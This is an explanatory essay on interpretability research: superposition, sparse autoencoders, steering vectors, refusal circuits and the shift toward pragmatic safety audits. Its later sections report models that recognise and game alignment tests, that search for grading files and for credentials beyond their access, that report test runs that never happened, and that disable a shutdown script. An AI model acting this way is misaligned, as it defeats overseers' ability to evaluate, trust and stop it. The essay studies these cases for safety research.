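Mechanistic interpretability began with the study of single neurons, as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Until about 2020, its researchers mostly studied image networks, where they found neurons that responded to recognizable things such as wheels and cars. When they turned to language models, they found a few equally clear neurons, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

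The leading explanation was superposition. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. A plane has only two axes, but it has room for three directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

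If only the first concept is present, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, so a network that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If the second and third concepts are both present, the activation is $(-1, 0)$, and their readings are each ½ instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and the activation is $(0, 0)$. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Under this scheme, neither of the two numbers in the activation represents a single concept.

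Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of superposition in small networks in 2022, a year before *Representation Engineering*. Researchers who accepted it had to find the directions before they could trace circuits. Their main tool became the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0$$

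Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. In the basic version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way. When its researchers amplified one of them, Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge even in unrelated conversations. They were steering the model with a direction from an SAE instead of one from a contrast pair. The "Dallas" and "Texas" steps that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude were features too.

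Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that in networks with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them are. He calls this a working hypothesis, and it does not take the field back to where it was before superposition, because a neuron also writes a direction. A feed-forward step adds

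$$\sum_i n_i(x)\, w_i$$

to the activation, where $n_i(x)$ is how active neuron $i$ is on input $x$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. A researcher who steers a model adds $\alpha v$, which is what a neuron would add if it were always equally active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". In open models, they found that neurons steered about as well as trained methods, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

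### What difference remains

If features and neurons both act as directions, the two approaches no longer differ in the size of the unit they study. One remaining difference is when researchers choose the concept. With LAT, they first choose a concept such as "honesty" and a set of prompts that bring it out. An SAE extracts features from activations without a concept chosen in advance, and researchers name the features afterward. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. For example, researchers used SAEs to discover that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

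The approaches also differ in what they explain, since a concept direction locates information and a circuit shows how the model computes and uses it. But a concept direction can also be a step in a computation, as a node in a circuit would be. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, swaps of this kind redirected 54% to 70% of the answers.

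### The dispute over the track record

Besides their argument from complexity, Hendrycks and Hiscott made a historical case against mechanistic interpretability in their AI Frontiers essay. They wrote that a decade of work had produced returns that were "roughly nonexistent", and went through its methods in turn:

- Pictures of what excites a neuron in an image network seemed to show neurons for things like whiskers, but many neurons also responded to unrelated features.
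- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role until researchers tried a different dataset.
- DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

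Some examples on the list are weaker than others. A saliency map does not describe the steps of a computation, so its failure is little evidence against circuit-level research. The BERT and DeepMind examples are fairer, but concept directions have failed in the same way. The Goldowsky-Dill probe, for example, did very well on one set of lies and worse than guessing on another. Findings that fail on new data are a problem for anyone who studies these models, whether they start from circuits or from representations.

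The most damaging development came in March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. They had tested whether SAE features could help detect prompts in which a user wants something harmful, including prompts disguised by a jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards). They trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. Detectors with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did less well on unfamiliar jailbreaks, while an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both. The team had expected a detector that used only a few clear features to cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

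The SAEs did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and the researchers corrected this before making the comparison. The decision also rested on more than one experiment. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues matched several apparent successes of SAEs with simpler methods. The DeepMind team still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behavior, and said it was not giving up on them for good. Later evidence has also been unfavorable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance.

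Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued in a discussion of the post that the DeepMind result is not a victory for the top-down approach, even though Zou counts probes as a representation engineering technique. He said that a probe is not an interpretability method if people use it only as a classifier and never use its direction, and that its success then counts against interpretability in general. The DeepMind team also raised the possibility that the model has no basic concept of harmful intent and that the probe was combining many other concepts. If so, the probe would be a good detector, but researchers would be wrong to treat its direction as one of the model's own concepts.

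Amodei's essay appeared a month after DeepMind's announcement and was far more optimistic. He bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become "a true 'MRI for AI'", a scan that could reveal a wide range of problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His evidence included an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. He conceded that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected there to be millions.

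Hendrycks and Hiscott pointed out that an MRI scan is an odd model for this goal, since it shows blood flow in regions of the brain and cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They concluded that the analogy favors top-down methods. They were right about MRI, but Amodei's forecast depends on what the tools can find, not on his choice of analogy.

Marks gave a more specific defense. He thinks interpretability is mostly valuable for supervising a model when nobody has data that isolates the problem. His example is a classifier that guesses professions from biographies and has learned to use gender as a clue. Without gender labels, or examples in which gender doesn't predict profession, researchers cannot build a contrast pair. With an SAE, they can look through the features the classifier uses and switch off the ones that concern gender. Marks admitted that deleting gendered words had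 also worked well on this task. A DeepMind researcher doubted that the problem would arise often, because people could usually get the examples they needed if they put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

That disagreement matters more for representation engineering than the past failures do, because LAT depends on suitable examples. Researchers can write prompts about honesty in an afternoon, but they may struggle to write prompts that separate what a model thinks is true from what its user thinks is true when the model knows more than they do.

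### Concept directions in safety audits

Alongside its work on circuits, Anthropic's interpretability team has adopted methods very close to the representation engineering methods of 2023. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits. One of the researchers was Jack Lindsey, who had led the study that traced the Dallas circuit. The team made each vector by prompting a model to act with different personalities and comparing its activations, much as Zou and colleagues had done for power-seeking.

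Concept directions soon became part of Anthropic's safety testing. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple vector, despite the years of work behind them.

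In its 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined the two traditions by using emotion vectors, persona vectors and SAE features. Its researchers chose many of the features from the top down, by listing concepts such as deception and reward hacking in advance and using contrast pairs to find matching ones. They then flagged training transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched a computer for files on how its work would be graded.

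In the same audit, the researchers steered the model on a task where it had searched for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" unexpectedly reduced the searching, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Subtracting the feature also reduced it, because the risky method never came up and the model used ordinary ones. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky act and its wrongness, and that at high strength the second part activates a "guilt/refusal circuit". The researchers inferred this circuit from behavior and did not trace it. They needed to propose a mechanism because they could not explain the result from the feature's label alone.

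A later audit, described in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), used natural language autoencoders rather than named directions or circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had introduced the method a few months earlier in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two train together to make the rebuilt activation as accurate as possible. In one transcript, the model reported results of test runs that had never taken place, and the description of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". Nobody had to choose a concept beforehand, but the descriptions can contain invented details, and they do not explain how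 the model computed anything.

### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Their new "pragmatic" approach is to start with a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning. The team said this was no longer mechanistic interpretability.

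One of their cases involved no internal analysis. A Gemini model solving math problems sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut down its computer before it could finish. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it plainly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Nanda, one of the field's founders, had already said in a 2025 interview with Wiblin that its most ambitious vision was probably dead. One commenter on the December announcement, a longtime skeptic who linked to the AI Frontiers essay, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". But the DeepMind team did not adopt the essay's reasoning. It attributed partial successes to an incomplete but useful understanding of models, said ambitious reverse-engineering should continue somewhere, and said it had changed course because of results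 on practical tasks.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favors work likely to help with safety within 18 months, along with research on models "at different levels of abstraction". That phrase sounds like Gell-Mann, but Lindsey gives more immediate reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models have misbehaved.

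### How a steering vector works inside a model

While these teams were moving away from complete explanations, other researchers were using circuit methods to explain steering itself. An early attempt used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but according to *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, SAEs give misleading results, partly because a steering vector can reduce a feature and an SAE can't represent a negative amount of one.

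Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) had more success in *What Drives Representation Steering?*. They studied vectors that make a model more or less likely to refuse requests, using three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model with and without steering and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Between 8% and 11% of the connections were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect. In the two models they checked, a random set twice as large reproduced less than 10%.

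They also compared a difference-of-means vector with two vectors made by training. The vectors were not very similar (cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42), but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit found for one vector also carried most of the effect of another. This helps explain why the similarity of two vectors is a poor guide to their effects, as Ong and colleagues found when they tried to predict side effects.

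The most informative result concerns attention. An attention head chooses which tokens to draw on and then copies information from them. Suppose it gives token $j$ the weight $p_j$, where the weights add up to 1, and transforms what it copies with a matrix $V$. If researchers add a steering vector $s$ to every token's activation $h_j$, the head's output becomes

$$\sum_j p_j (h_j + s)V = \sum_j p_j h_j V + sV$$

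The extra term $sV$ is the same for every prompt, apart from some rescaling. The vector can therefore pass through the head without changing which tokens it attends to. To test this, Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention weights at their unsteered values, and steering lost only about 9% of its effect. When they froze the copied information instead, steering lost 64%. They also found a head that worked against the intended effect, which fits the inverted vectors that Torop and colleagues later reported.

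The study covers one concept and one steering layer per model, and it provides little evidence about what the feed-forward steps contribute. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) suggests where the refusal signal comes from without steering. It identifies some heads that detect harmful requests and others that write the refusal direction. The researchers swapped the detecting heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts while holding the other computation fixed. In five of six models, the refusal heads responded as expected to swaps in both directions. The swaps accounted for 20% to 35% of the difference between the prompts in one direction and 39% to 71% in the other, so other routes must also contribute.

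Circuit analysis can also change how researchers label a direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma 2 9B into two components. Amplifying one made the model talk about safety, while amplifying the other made it deflect the question. Tests at different layers suggested that the components act through two separate circuits rather than feeding into a single one. A researcher who started with the concept of refusal and stopped after finding one direction would not have seen this distinction.

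Some effects have no compact circuit. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes a model that could detect vectors added to its activations. Disabling the five most important attention heads at any layer changed its detection rate by less than 3%. Zou and colleagues would have expected more results like this one.

These studies suggest treating a named direction as a hypothesis about what a model is doing, which researchers have to test. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths, so no single name could describe it. Researchers can test a proposed name on new data, at several strengths, and by tracing what produces the direction and what it affects.

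### Did either side win?

Supporters of the top-down view can point out that the leading teams in circuit-level research have given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal and routinely look for directions that match concepts they chose in advance. But those teams attribute the change to the success of simple methods and the urgency of safety work, and neither reason depends on networks being complex systems. The refusal studies are also a problem for the strong form of the view, because the circuit through which a steering vector acts turned out to be small enough to find.

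It is about as plausible that circuit research absorbed representation engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* counts the search for chosen concepts as part of mechanistic interpretability, and its authors include Lindsey, Nanda and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill. Goldowsky-Dill built a deception probe from the 2023 contrast data. Yet auditors often use a direction without tracing a circuit, and DeepMind's team says its new program is not mechanistic interpretability.

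The evidence better supports the view that the tools were never exclusive to either approach. Researchers were using contrast pairs, probes and PCA before anyone contrasted the two approaches, and Anthropic's circuit researchers were steering Claude with SAE features while representation engineers were steering other models with differences of means. The lasting division is between asking whether a model is misbehaving and asking why, and Anthropic's auditors asked both about the same model.
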